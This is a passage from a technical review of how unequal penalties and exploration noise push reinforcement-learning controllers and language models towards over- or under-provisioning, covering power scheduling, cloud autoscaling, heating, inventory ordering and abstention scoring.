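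In the most direct test, Pramita and O'Sullivan started with a lean policy that copied the solver's schedules. They trained it further with different amounts of added noise, then switched the noise off and counted the generators.

| Probability of reversing a decision in training | Best fleet for the noisy rule | Fleet of the trained policy | Total cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 4.5% |
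| 0.02 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 27.8 | 19.1 | 62% |

Only the noise differed between these runs, so they are good evidence that exploration noise causes spare capacity. The policy trained with the most noise ran four more generators than the one trained without added noise, yet it served less of the demand, 99.68% against 99.99%. Noise evidently also worsened the timing of its decisions.

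In a further experiment, the noise came from the agents themselves. Training began with PPO policies that copied the merit-order rule and ran 13.8 generators. With the usual training settings, the fleet grew to between 22.6 and 24.9 generators over a million steps. Those settings include an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for random decisions, which stops an agent from settling too early. Without the bonus, the fleet grew only to between 15.8 and 18.8.

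An entropy bonus can also change which policy is best, even if nothing goes wrong during training. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two situations. In the first, a tenth of the available actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the second, every action loses 1. The first is better for an agent that picks the right action. With the paper's bonus, however, the value of a situation is roughly its best reward plus the logarithm of the width of the range of actions that achieve it. Actions run from −1 to 1, so these ranges are 0.2 and 2 wide, which makes the first situation worth $1 + \ln 0.2 \approx -0.6$ and the second $-1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.3$. An agent trained with the bonus until it converged chose the second, while PPO chose the first.

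An entropy bonus should favour ample capacity, because most individual decisions are harmless when plenty of generators are running, whereas a lean schedule needs nearly all of them to be right. This can be an advantage in a system that may change after training. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training with such a bonus optimizes a bound on performance under certain disturbances to the rewards and the environment. A designer who wants that robustness still has to choose the size of the bonus, which then affects the capacity margin even though it isn't in the list of costs.

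### Where the insurance explanation fits badly

One PPO variant learned from scratch without an entropy bonus. By the end of training its noise was only 0.07, which should have justified 18 or 19 generators, but it still ran 26 or 27. It may have learned to run that many earlier, when it was noisier, and then explored too little to find a schedule with fewer. We can't tell from the final noise level alone.

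The runs with the two highest levels of added noise also fell well short of the prediction, with 17.8 generators instead of 22.4 and 19.1 instead of 27.8. At the highest level, the fleet was still growing steeply when training ended, so the cautious step size may have held it back. At the second-highest level, the fleet had almost stopped growing, so more training would probably not have closed the gap.

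DQN fits the noise explanation worst. Pramita and O'Sullivan started it from a copy of the merit-order rule and held its exploration constant. With a 0.5% chance of reversing each decision, the fleet grew from 12.7 generators to about 20, compared with a prediction of about 15. Raising the chance to 10% brought the fleet to 27.3. That increase of roughly seven generators matched the prediction, but most of it came between 0.5% and 2%, where the predicted increase was only about two. The policy was also unstable, and with the noise off its fleet jumped between 14 and 48 generators from one checkpoint to the next.

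Exploration affects DQN here, even though Q-learning still learns the path along the edge in the cliff-walking example, because there are 51 separate decisions each hour. DQN assumes perfect behaviour in later hours, but it estimates the value of switching each generator on or off from data in which the other 50 were switched partly at random in the same hour.

Pramita and O'Sullivan suggest *relative overgeneralisation*, a known problem when several learners share a task, as the explanation for the drift that remains with almost no noise. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) describes it as a preference for a worse joint outcome because each agent's part in it brings a higher reward when the other agents act arbitrarily. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a small game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive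 the same reward. The reward is 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $p$, agent 1 expects $3p - 6(1-p)$ from A and $-6p$ from B or C, so A is better only when $p$ exceeds 2/5. At the start both agents choose at random, so $p$ is 1/3, and A averages −3 while B and C average −2. Both agents learn to avoid A and never reach the best outcome.

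A generator faces a similar choice. Staying off saves money only if the right other generators are on, while running is safe whatever the others do. With a very large penalty for unserved energy, a few hours in which too many generators were off can largely determine the estimated value of staying off. The learners also keep changing their decisions as they learn, which might create enough uncertainty to favor running even when deliberate exploration is close to zero. Pramita and O'Sullivan offer this only as a hypothesis, and they did not test the obvious alternative, a policy that chooses the generators jointly or one after another, with each choice based on the previous ones.

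### Imitation and cautious fine-tuning

Since most of the excess came from exploration, the remedy was to start near a good policy and explore much less. Pramita and O'Sullivan first trained PPO to copy the solver's schedules for 300 practice cases. The policy matched nearly all the individual decisions but left 1.4% of demand unserved, because small mistakes led it into situations that the solver's schedules never reach, where it had no examples to copy. Its fuel and start-up cost was 0.9% below the optimum only because of this unserved demand. With unserved energy priced, its cost was 253% above the optimum.

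They then continued training with the real costs as the reward, a learning rate a third as large, a tighter limit on each update and no entropy bonus. They also subtracted the solver's cost for the same hour from the agent's cost. This makes the reward less variable without changing the best policy, because nothing the agent does affects the amount subtracted. Within 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the agent had eliminated most of the shortages by adding one or two generators.

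The best configuration ran 14.8 generators and came within 2.6% of the optimum on fuel and start-up cost. When unserved energy and surplus were also priced, its cost was about 5% above the optimum, half the gap of the best merit-order rule. In a separate comparison of policies that copied the rule, those trained further with cautious settings stayed near 14 generators for a million steps, while those with the usual settings drifted above 22. The cautious settings changed several things at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of smaller steps from that of less noise.

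The fine-tuned policies still kept capacity about 16% above demand, compared with the solver's 3%, and they left 20 to 31 megawatt-hours unserved per case because some generators started or stopped at the wrong time. But the solver ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster when Pramita and O'Sullivan let it skip the generator-hours that the policy marked as off with near certainty, and the resulting schedules cost 0.10 to 0.25% more than the best known ones. An agent trained from scratch reached the same confidence on only 5% of decisions, and using those made the solver slower.

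The remedy depends on having good solutions to copy, which an exact solver can supply here because demand is known. Real operators have to estimate demand, so some of the spare capacity that counts as excess in this study would be a sensible reserve for them, and Pramita and O'Sullivan expect that over-commitment may cost less in that case. The formula for the running example supports this. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 adds 26 units when demand is certain, about 11 when demand has a standard deviation of 20, and 6 when it has a standard deviation of 40, because the standard deviations of independent sources of uncertainty combine to less than their sum. The study also leaves out hydropower and storage, which could cover some random dropouts.

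### Pessimistic and risk-sensitive learning

A learning method can also add caution through the way it estimates value. Suppose ample capacity costs 30 every hour, while lean capacity costs 20 in nine hours out of ten and 110 in the tenth. Lean capacity is slightly cheaper on average, at 29. But if the learner changes its estimate twice as much after a higher-than-expected cost as after an equally large error in the other direction, its estimate for lean capacity settles at about 36, where the upward and downward changes balance. It therefore chooses ample capacity. The effect resembles that of a higher penalty ratio, although the reward is unchanged.

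*DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) studied unequal learning of this kind, which neuroscientists had proposed as a model of dopamine neurons. On simulated control tasks, the simple version with two learning rates performed poorly because the pessimistic estimates did not settle. A smoother version that combined optimistic and pessimistic estimates learned well. It based its decisions on the median of the learning signals, so pessimism in one component need not make the whole policy cautious.

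Many agents store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, and changing how often each one is replayed can have a similar effect. In the running example, if hours with demand above 126 units were replayed twice as often as they really occur, the best capacity for that altered record would be about 132. *Replay For Safety* (2021) deliberately altered the replay in a version of the cliff world where moves have random results. Ordinary Q-learning found the route with the highest average return, which was also the most dangerous. With the altered replay, it took a safer route with a slightly lower average return.

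Other designers put caution into the objective. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an inventory example in which the policy that is best on average restocks to 8 units once 2 or fewer remain. Under an objective that focuses on the worst fifth of outcomes, the policy still restocks to 8 but does so once 5 or fewer remain, so it holds more stock. This extra stock is part of the intended margin if the owner cares that much about bad outcomes, but it is excess margin if someone added the risk term only to make results look steadier.

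Mild risk aversion can make returns much less variable with little loss in average return. In a grid world with a hazardous region, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) penalized variance in the agent's returns. A moderate penalty cut the variance by 83% and left the average return about the same. The largest penalty cut the variance further, but the agent avoided the hazardous region more than it should have, and its average return fell slightly.

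Pessimism can also reduce capacity, however. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pessimistic learner with a fixed record of past sales should lean towards *low* estimates of demand, and so a lower stock target, because stockouts leave the record with little information about high demand. The paper recommends that a learner that can still collect data instead assume high demand at first and overstock, which reveals demand that a smaller stock would have hidden. As data accumulate, the target falls towards the optimum. A company that stopped the process early would be left with excess stock that no longer helped it learn about demand.

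Learning from a fixed record can work much worse without pessimism. In a simulated pricing problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a retailer had 20 periods to sell 30 perishable units. A method without pessimism reached about 25% of the optimal result because it overestimated the value of prices that were rare in the record. Three pessimistic methods reached 92 to 93%, while copying the recorded decisions reached 96.8%.

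Risk aversion can also lower an order. For a vendor who doesn't know the distribution of demand, *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds that greater risk aversion reduces the best order when the product's cost is high relative to its selling price, and may increase it when the cost is low. An unsold expensive item is a serious loss. For servers and power plants, where a shortage is usually the worst outcome, risk aversion is more likely to add capacity.

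### Rare, large penalties

A high penalty ratio usually goes with rare shortages, and rare shortages are hard to learn from. Suppose lean capacity saves 20 an hour compared with ample capacity, but one hour in a hundred brings a shortage that costs 1,000. Lean capacity still saves 10 an hour on average. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result will value lean capacity at close to 20 after a long period without shortages. A single shortage then drops the estimate to about −80, and the learner switches to ample capacity.

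Recovery is slow because the learner now tries lean capacity only when it explores. It needs about 16 tries without a shortage before lean capacity looks better again, which takes about 320 hours if it explores one hour in twenty. Once it returns to lean capacity, it runs for only about 100 hours before the next shortage, so it spends roughly three quarters of its time with the worse option. A learner that overrates lean capacity corrects its mistake much faster, because it keeps using lean capacity and soon has a shortage.

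*Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the "Boring Areas Trap" and notes that a very small learning rate makes it rare. In the example, moving the estimate by a thousandth instead of a tenth would reduce the drop after a shortage from 100 to about 1. According to *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (2021), a learner that never explores cannot escape the trap if the dull option always gives the same reward. Early penalties can have a related effect on whose advice a learner takes. In a grid-world experiment in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), a learner that ranked five teachers by accumulated reward chose the most cautious one 93% of the time.

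These traps come from simple problems, and large systems can fail in less orderly ways. Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, trained agents to order stock from a slow supplier and a faster, more expensive one, with a penalty of 495 per period for each unit of unmet demand. Some runs of PPO and another standard method ended at very high cost. Their own method, which collects data with one policy and trains a second for use, had no such collapses when it started from scratch. The severe penalty probably contributed to the difficulty, but the four-period delay on regular orders may have too, and the experiments did not separate the two. Very high costs can come from far too much stock or far too little, so they do not show whether the failed policies had become too cautious.

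## What has been measured in operating systems?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an unequal penalty is to train the same agent on the same task several times and change only the penalty, but few studies do this. Most choose one set of reward weights and compare the trained agent with a rule or with other learners, so the results also depend on the training method, what each controller can observe and how well tuned the rule is. Nearly all the measurements come from simulators.

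### One penalty, six learning methods

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, RLScale-Bench, is the broadest comparison with a fixed penalty. Every 15 seconds, an agent can add or remove up to two replicas (copies) of a simulated cloud service, which always has between one and ten. With the penalties given earlier, 0.01 per step for each replica and 1.0 for each violation, an extra replica raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than one percentage point.

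The benchmark covers six learning methods. PPO, DQN and A2C choose directly among the five possible changes, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG produce a continuous number that the benchmark converts into one of the five. Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times, with different random seeds, for 50,000 steps on traffic that follows a random walk. They then tested every agent on that traffic and on five other patterns. They compared the agents with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, a rule that adjusts the number of replicas to keep processors about 70% busy.

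The rule averaged 2.0 to 3.0 replicas, and the learned agents that worked averaged 2.7 to 3.8. The table compares the rule with PPO and with SAC, which generally had the fewest violations among the learned agents. The costs include only replicas.

| Traffic | Violations, rule | Violations, PPO | Violations, SAC | PPO's cost above the rule's | SAC's cost above the rule's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
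| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random walk (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost. The extra cost comes from about half a replica, or 0.005 a step, and it prevented about 16 violations per run. Under the reward this is a good trade if a run has fewer than about 3,000 steps. (The paper describes runs of 240 steps but counts up to 989 violations in one, so the true length is unclear.)

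On the first three patterns, the rule gave equally good service with fewer replicas, so no penalty weight could justify the agents' extra ones. The extra replicas must come from the training method or from testing agents on traffic they had not trained on. On the sudden spike, PPO and SAC ran many more replicas than the rule and still had more violations on average, though the results varied widely between seeds. Much of their spare capacity was evidently running at the wrong time.

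All five DDPG agents ran a single replica regardless of traffic, and they had between 125 and 989 violations on every traffic pattern except the constant one. This policy did not minimize the total penalty, because even ten replicas incurred a penalty of only 0.10 per step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the conversion of the agent's continuous output into discrete actions. A small change in the output usually leaves the action the same, so the agent gets almost no information about which way to adjust its output. They add that 50,000 training steps may have been too few.

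TD3 used the same conversion and reward, and its agents went to both extremes in the number of replicas they ran. Its reported averages and spreads match what you would get if three agents ran one replica and two ran all ten.

The same penalty led to the smallest possible number of replicas, the largest, and several in between, depending on the method and the seed. Zhang and colleagues never trained an agent with a different violation penalty, such as 0.1 or 10, so their results cannot show how many of the extra replicas the penalty caused.

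### Changing the weights after training

Some studies vary the weights, but only when scoring an agent after training. *Learning to Remember* applied 81 combinations of weights to recorded runs, so its results can't show how much capacity an agent would hold if it had been trained with other weights.

*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) used the same shortcut for heating and cooling in five cities, because retraining at each weight would have taken too much computing. It acknowledges that retraining would be the better comparison.

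*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared a learned controller with a model predictive controller in a real home. The learned controller had a fixed discomfort penalty of 3 dollars per degree-hour, which the researchers had tuned by hand in simulations. The model predictive controller adjusted its penalty as it ran to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below about 10%. Any difference in energy use between the two therefore partly reflects their different penalties.

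### A heating controller retrained at each weight

The clearest measurement of the penalty's effect comes from *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). They simulated a house in Brussels where a controller sets the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. The reward subtracts the energy used and a weight times the number of degrees by which the temperature is outside a comfort band. At a weight of 1, being one degree outside the band lowers the reward as much as using energy at a rate of 0.5 kilowatt-hours per square metre per day.

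Liebeskind and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG agents at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 and at 100, with five seeds at each weight. DDPG worked here, where the heat pump's power is continuous. They also ran a planner that minimized the same weighted sum and used a model of the house to make a new 24-hour plan at every step. The tests covered three two-week periods outside summer.

At the lowest weights, the optimal policy was to leave the heating off, which resulted in 2,390 degree-hours outside the comfort band. Energy use rose most steeply between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Between weights of 0.375 and 2, the learned agents' energy use rose by only 5 to 9%, while discomfort fell by a factor of about seven.

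| Controller | Weight | Energy (kWh per square metre) | Degree-hours outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat-style controller | none | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC | 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Planner | 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG | 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| Planner | 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |

At a weight of 2, the learned agents did not overheat the house. They used slightly less energy than the planner but left about twice as much discomfort. Measured by the reward, SAC did 9% worse than the planner and DDPG 12% worse, so imperfect training here led to too little heating at the wrong times rather than a larger margin.

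Raising the weight from 2 to 100 increased energy use by 47% for SAC and 33% for DDPG. The planner's energy use rose only about 7% between weights of 2 and 1,000, and nearly all of that increase came below 100. SAC's extra heating was justified under this reward. At a weight of 100, one degree-hour of discomfort is penalised as much as 2.1 kilowatt-hours per square metre, which is almost the whole energy use of a two-week test. SAC used 0.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre more than the planner but had about half a degree-hour less discomfort, so their total penalties were about the same.

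DDPG at a weight of 100 used 23% more energy than the planner and left more discomfort, so it did worse however the two are weighted. The planner's additional information may explain part of the gap. It estimated the temperatures inside the walls and floor and received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, while the agents did neither.

Comparing SAC only with the ordinary controller would have been misleading. SAC used 16% less energy than that controller at a weight of 2 and 24% more at a weight of 100, so a study that tested only one weight could have concluded either that learning saves energy or that it wastes energy. Studies usually use a single weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 heating and cooling studies in which 68 reward structures had weights chosen by trial.

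Their own experiment comes close to isolating the penalty's effect, although they also tuned the training settings separately for each weight. It covers one house and assumes perfect weather forecasts. With uncertain forecasts, the best margin would be larger and might depend differently on the weight.

### Penalties that rank one shortage above another

Penalties can also differ between kinds of shortage. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Palli and Bandaru, 2026) studies devices that send computing tasks either to small servers nearby or to a distant cloud. The nearby servers are fast until a queue builds up. In the smallest of the four simulated systems, the cloud is always too slow. Half the tasks are critical, with a time limit of 50 milliseconds, and half are analytics tasks, with a limit of 90 milliseconds. The operator weights a late critical task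 at 10 and a late analytics task at 2.

This creates a reserve, although it is not a penalty ratio between too little and too much capacity. A policy that protects critical tasks has to leave room on the nearby servers that analytics tasks could have used.

Golla and colleagues compared three rewards, each with a bonus of 1 for finishing a task on time. The flat reward subtracts 6 for any late task. The weighted reward subtracts 10 for one kind of late task and 2 for the other, for an intended ratio of 5. But a late task also misses the bonus, so the effective penalties are 11 and 3, a ratio of 3.7. The corrected reward subtracts 10.67 and 1.33, which makes the effective penalties 11.67 and 2.33 and restores the ratio of 5.

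Golla and colleagues trained PPO with ten seeds for each reward. The system is small enough to solve exactly, so they also calculated the lowest possible cost and the policy that a perfect learner would reach under each reward. This separates the effect of the reward from the effect of training, which few other studies can do.

| Reward and learner | Late critical tasks | Late analytics tasks | All late tasks | Tasks sent to nearby servers | Cost above optimum |
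|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, perfect learner | 10.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 94.9% | 95% |
| Flat, PPO | 11.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 94.3% | 117% |
| Weighted, perfect learner | 2.4% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 1% |
| Weighted, PPO | 2.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 91.4% | 11% |
| Corrected, perfect learner | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 91.1% | 0% |
| Corrected, PPO | 2.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 91.3% | 9% |

Weighting the penalty roughly halved PPO's cost to the operator, even though 50% more tasks were late. An operator watching only the overall rate of late tasks would have concluded that the service had worsened. Nearly all of the improvement came from the reward. Training added about 10 percentage points to the gap under the weighted reward and about 20 under the flat one.

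Weighted penalties help only if the algorithm can learn the task well. A2C stayed far from the optimum with either reward, at 160% above it with flat penalties and 262% above it with weighted ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In three larger systems, with up to four nearby servers and up to three classes of task, PPO was 41 to 76% above the optimum with the weighted or corrected reward and 137 to 286% above it with the flat reward. In the two systems with three classes, a simple tuned rule beat every agent. Training for ten times as long did not help in the largest system. The agents there missed 2.6% of critical tasks, compared with 1.0% under the optimal policy, but with the weighted reward they missed fewer of the least valuable tasks than the optimal policy did. Training had left them with too little protection against the more serious kind of shortage, whereas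 the power-plant agents of Pramita and O'Sullivan had ended up with far too much.

Comparing the three trained versions of PPO isolates the effect of the penalties at one set of operator values. Golla and colleagues also varied the ratio between the two classes from 1 to 50, but only for perfect learners. The flat reward's gap from the optimum grew from 17% at a ratio of 2 to 589% at 50. The weighted reward stayed within 1.5% of the optimum up to a ratio of 10 but was 27% above it at 50, where the bonus is large compared with the small penalty for analytics tasks.

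### Two older sweeps

Two earlier studies varied the strength of a penalty and retrained the policy. *Strategic bidding in freight transport using deep reinforcement learning* (van Heeswijk, 2021) models a shipper that offers a price for moving a container and a carrier that names the price it wants, each without seeing the other's price. In the simplest case, there is one container a day, and moving it costs the carrier 1 and is worth 2 to the shipper, so they have a gain of 1 to divide. If the shipper's offer fails, the shipper incurs a penalty, which is larger for lower offers.

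Over-action here means offering more than necessary. Van Heeswijk multiplied the shipper's penalty by factors from 0 to 5 and left the carrier's unchanged.

| Penalty factor | Shipper's share of the gain | Carrier's share | Transport capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 21% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 34% | 99% |
| 1 | 40% | 43% | 99% |
| 2 | 32% | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 26% | 58% | 99% |

A broker kept the rest. As the penalty grew, the shipper's average offer rose from roughly 1.36 to 1.74, but it shipped at most one percentage point more. Only the penalty differed between these runs. The effect is partly indirect, though, because the carrier was learning at the same time and could raise its price against a more cautious shipper.

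Van Heeswijk had introduced the penalty to make learning possible. Without it, a failed offer earns zero, so the agent can't tell whether to offer more or less. In a harder version with up to ten containers a day, two cautious agents with a penalty factor of 2 used 89% of the usable capacity, compared with 1% when neither had a penalty. The penalty was therefore necessary for the harder market to function, although it was a pure loss to one shipper in the simple market. It also determined how much the shipper overpaid, so a designer who chose the penalty only for stable learning would also have set the overpayment.

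In *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent to use surplus wind and solar power in California by storing it in a battery or turning it into hydrogen. The agent's reward is profit minus a penalty for trying to charge the battery beyond its capacity or draw out more than it holds. Because this penalty applies to excessive action, increasing it makes the agent more conservative.

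Once the penalty passed a certain strength, the agent concentrated on avoiding it and profit fell. The penalty's strength mattered more when the agent had no forecast of the coming surplus, as expected if caution is a response to uncertainty. Kang and colleagues chose a penalty factor of 100, with which the agent earned about 90% of the highest possible profit without a forecast and 94% with one. A separate filter already reduced any impossible command to a feasible one, so a stronger penalty would have reduced profit to prevent commands that could do little harm.

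### Margins set by people

Human operators also respond to unequal penalties. On Google's internal cloud, teams set a limit on the memory and processing power that each job may use. A job that exceeds its memory limit can be killed, so people request more than they need. Google charges teams for what they reserve and counts it against a quota, but Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that both measures have only a limited effect because running short is much worse than reserving too much. Pavlenko, Cahoon and colleagues (2024) report that many customers of Microsoft's database services also consistently reserved enough for their peak workload and did not scale down afterwards.

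Google built Autopilot to set these limits automatically. It runs many simple forecasting rules on a job's past usage and picks the one that would have performed best. This approach borrows from reinforcement learning but does not train a neural-network policy. The score gives one weight to *overruns* (under-action, in this report's terms), when a job needs more than its limit, and another to *underruns* (over-action), when part of the limit goes unused. Two further weights discourage frequent changes to the limit and to the chosen rule.

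Other parts of the design are also asymmetric. Limits rise quickly when usage grows and fall slowly afterwards. For memory, Autopilot uses the peak usage in each five-minute window, because running out of memory kills the task, while a CPU shortage only slows it down.

Jobs managed by Autopilot left 23% of their limits unused, compared with 46% for jobs whose limits people had set. At those rates, a job that uses 100 gigabytes would reserve about 130 with Autopilot and about 185 with a limit set by a person. The number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory also fell by a factor of 10.

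These figures come from real workloads rather than a simulator, but they don't isolate the effect of Autopilot's weights. Teams chose which jobs to enrol. Autopilot also had detailed usage records and could revise limits far more often than a person would. Those two advantages probably explain most of the gain, because Autopilot reduced both unused capacity and the number of killed jobs. With the same information and freedom to adjust, a lower penalty on overruns would have reduced unused capacity but increased the number of killed jobs.

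## Do language models respond to unequal penalties in the same way?

An unequal penalty can affect a language model through its prompt or its training. If an operator describes the penalty in a prompt and asks for a decision, the penalty matters only if the model works out what it implies. Developers can also build the penalty into the reward that trains the model, which is closer to how the policies described so far were trained.

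### Ordering stock from a description of the costs

The newsvendor problem is a convenient test of the first case because it has an exact answer. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three models a product that sells for 12 francs and is worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Under-action here means ordering less than customers want, and over-action means ordering more.

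If a unit costs 3 francs, a missed sale loses 9 francs and an unsold unit loses 3, so the penalty ratio is 3 and the best order is 225. If a unit costs 9 francs, the ratio is 1/3 and the best order is 75. Each model ordered for 15 rounds and received the result of each round before the next. The human figures come from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

| Who orders | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | Reduction |
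|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

People adjusted too little, and the models adjusted far less. LLaMA-8B even ordered more when units became expensive. How much profit this loses depends on the ratio of the penalties. At a cost of 3, an order of 182 still earns about 96% of the best expected profit, but at a cost of 9, an order of 175 loses more than 80 francs a round on average, while the best order earns about 115.

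Researchers call the human pattern the pull-to-centre effect. A common explanation is that people start from average demand, here about 150, and don't move far enough from it. Fear of losing money can't fully explain this, because people show the same pattern when every possible order makes a profit.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models pick up the habit from human text. But GPT-4 ordered more than average demand at both costs, so "pull to the centre" is only a rough description of what it did. It ordered 181 and 176 units at the two costs when demand was normal, and 168 and 164 when demand had a long upper tail. Its orders at the lower cost happened to be close to the best ones, which were 184 and 165, but it wouldn't be fair to credit it with following the ratio, since its order hardly depended on the cost.

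Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the same pull with an anchoring factor $\alpha$, defined by

$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^* - \mu),$$

where $q$ is the order, $\mu$ average demand and $q^*$ the best order. A model that orders the best amount scores 0, and one that orders average demand scores 1. For a product with a high profit margin, GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so its orders were on the wrong side of the average. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring. A prompt that encouraged slower reflection cut the score of another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, from 0.70 to 0.26.

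Much of the problem seems to be that the models don't calculate the best order. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues put the formula for it in the prompt and changed demand to between 901 and 1,200. When the cost rose, GPT-4o now lowered its order by the full 150 units and GPT-4 by 132, but LLaMA-8B changed its order by only 1. Liu and colleagues blame the models' architecture because some bias remained even with the formula. That may be right for LLaMA-8B, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's results well.

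### Newer models

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested three later models on 1,320 ordering tasks, in which demand could shift and some deliveries arrived late or not at all. The prompts gave the profit on each sale and the cost of holding a unit for one period. The ratio of profit to holding cost was 1, 4 or 19. The table gives the share of periods that ended with stock left over, which should rise with the ratio.

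| Who orders | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 19 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ordering rule | 47.0% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.7% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.4% | 54.6% | 58.1% | 3.7 |
| Rule, using Gemini's forecasts | 58.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 10.5 |

Delivery delays prevent these shares from matching the critical ratio, so Baek and colleagues compare only how much the shares rise. Their levels are also hard to compare because the rule counts lost deliveries as still on their way, and so orders too little.

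All three models adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the rule did. The weak response cost the most at a ratio of 1. With steady demand and a four-period delay, Gemini 3 Flash earned 84% of the highest conceivable profit at a ratio of 19, close to the rule's 88%. At a ratio of 1, it earned under 2%, compared with the rule's 52%. The likely cause is too much stock, because at that ratio a unit left over for one period costs as much as a lost sale.

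Even so, Gemini 3 Flash beat the rule on average across all the tasks, because it detected lost deliveries and changes in demand. When Gemini made the forecasts and the rule placed the orders, the combination kept most of the rule's response to the penalty. A model can also write the ordering rule. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines a policy written by GPT-5.6 Sol that sets a target for projected stock and adjusts it for uncertainty. When its parameters were fitted by simulation, the adjustment lowered costs in all 19 settings, by 0.45% on average. In this design the penalty enters through the simulated costs, so the model doesn't have to set the level of caution for a given ratio.

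Small models can fail on simpler decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. Needless support (over-action) carried a penalty of 100 and a missed dropout (under-action) a penalty of 1,000, so support was worthwhile once the chance of dropping out reached 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned penalties, although the evidence about the student was the same.

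Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models. Similarly, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models came closer to maximising expected payoff than conversational ones. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to be a key difference. The stronger models of late 2026 may therefore follow a stated ratio much better than GPT-4 did, but the InventoryBench results of Baek and colleagues are a reason to test whether they do.

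### Rewards for abstaining

When the penalty is part of training, the language model often has to choose between answering a question and abstaining. Under-action is abstaining when the answer would have been right, and over-action is giving a wrong answer. Caution therefore means answering less often, whereas for servers it means provisioning more capacity.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

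$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Multiplying the expected score from answering by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so answering has a positive expected score only when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. In the second case the penalty ratio is 1/9, because abstaining when the answer would have been right forgoes 1 point and answering wrongly loses 9. Ordinary marking gives 0 for both a wrong answer and a blank, which corresponds to a threshold of 0, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

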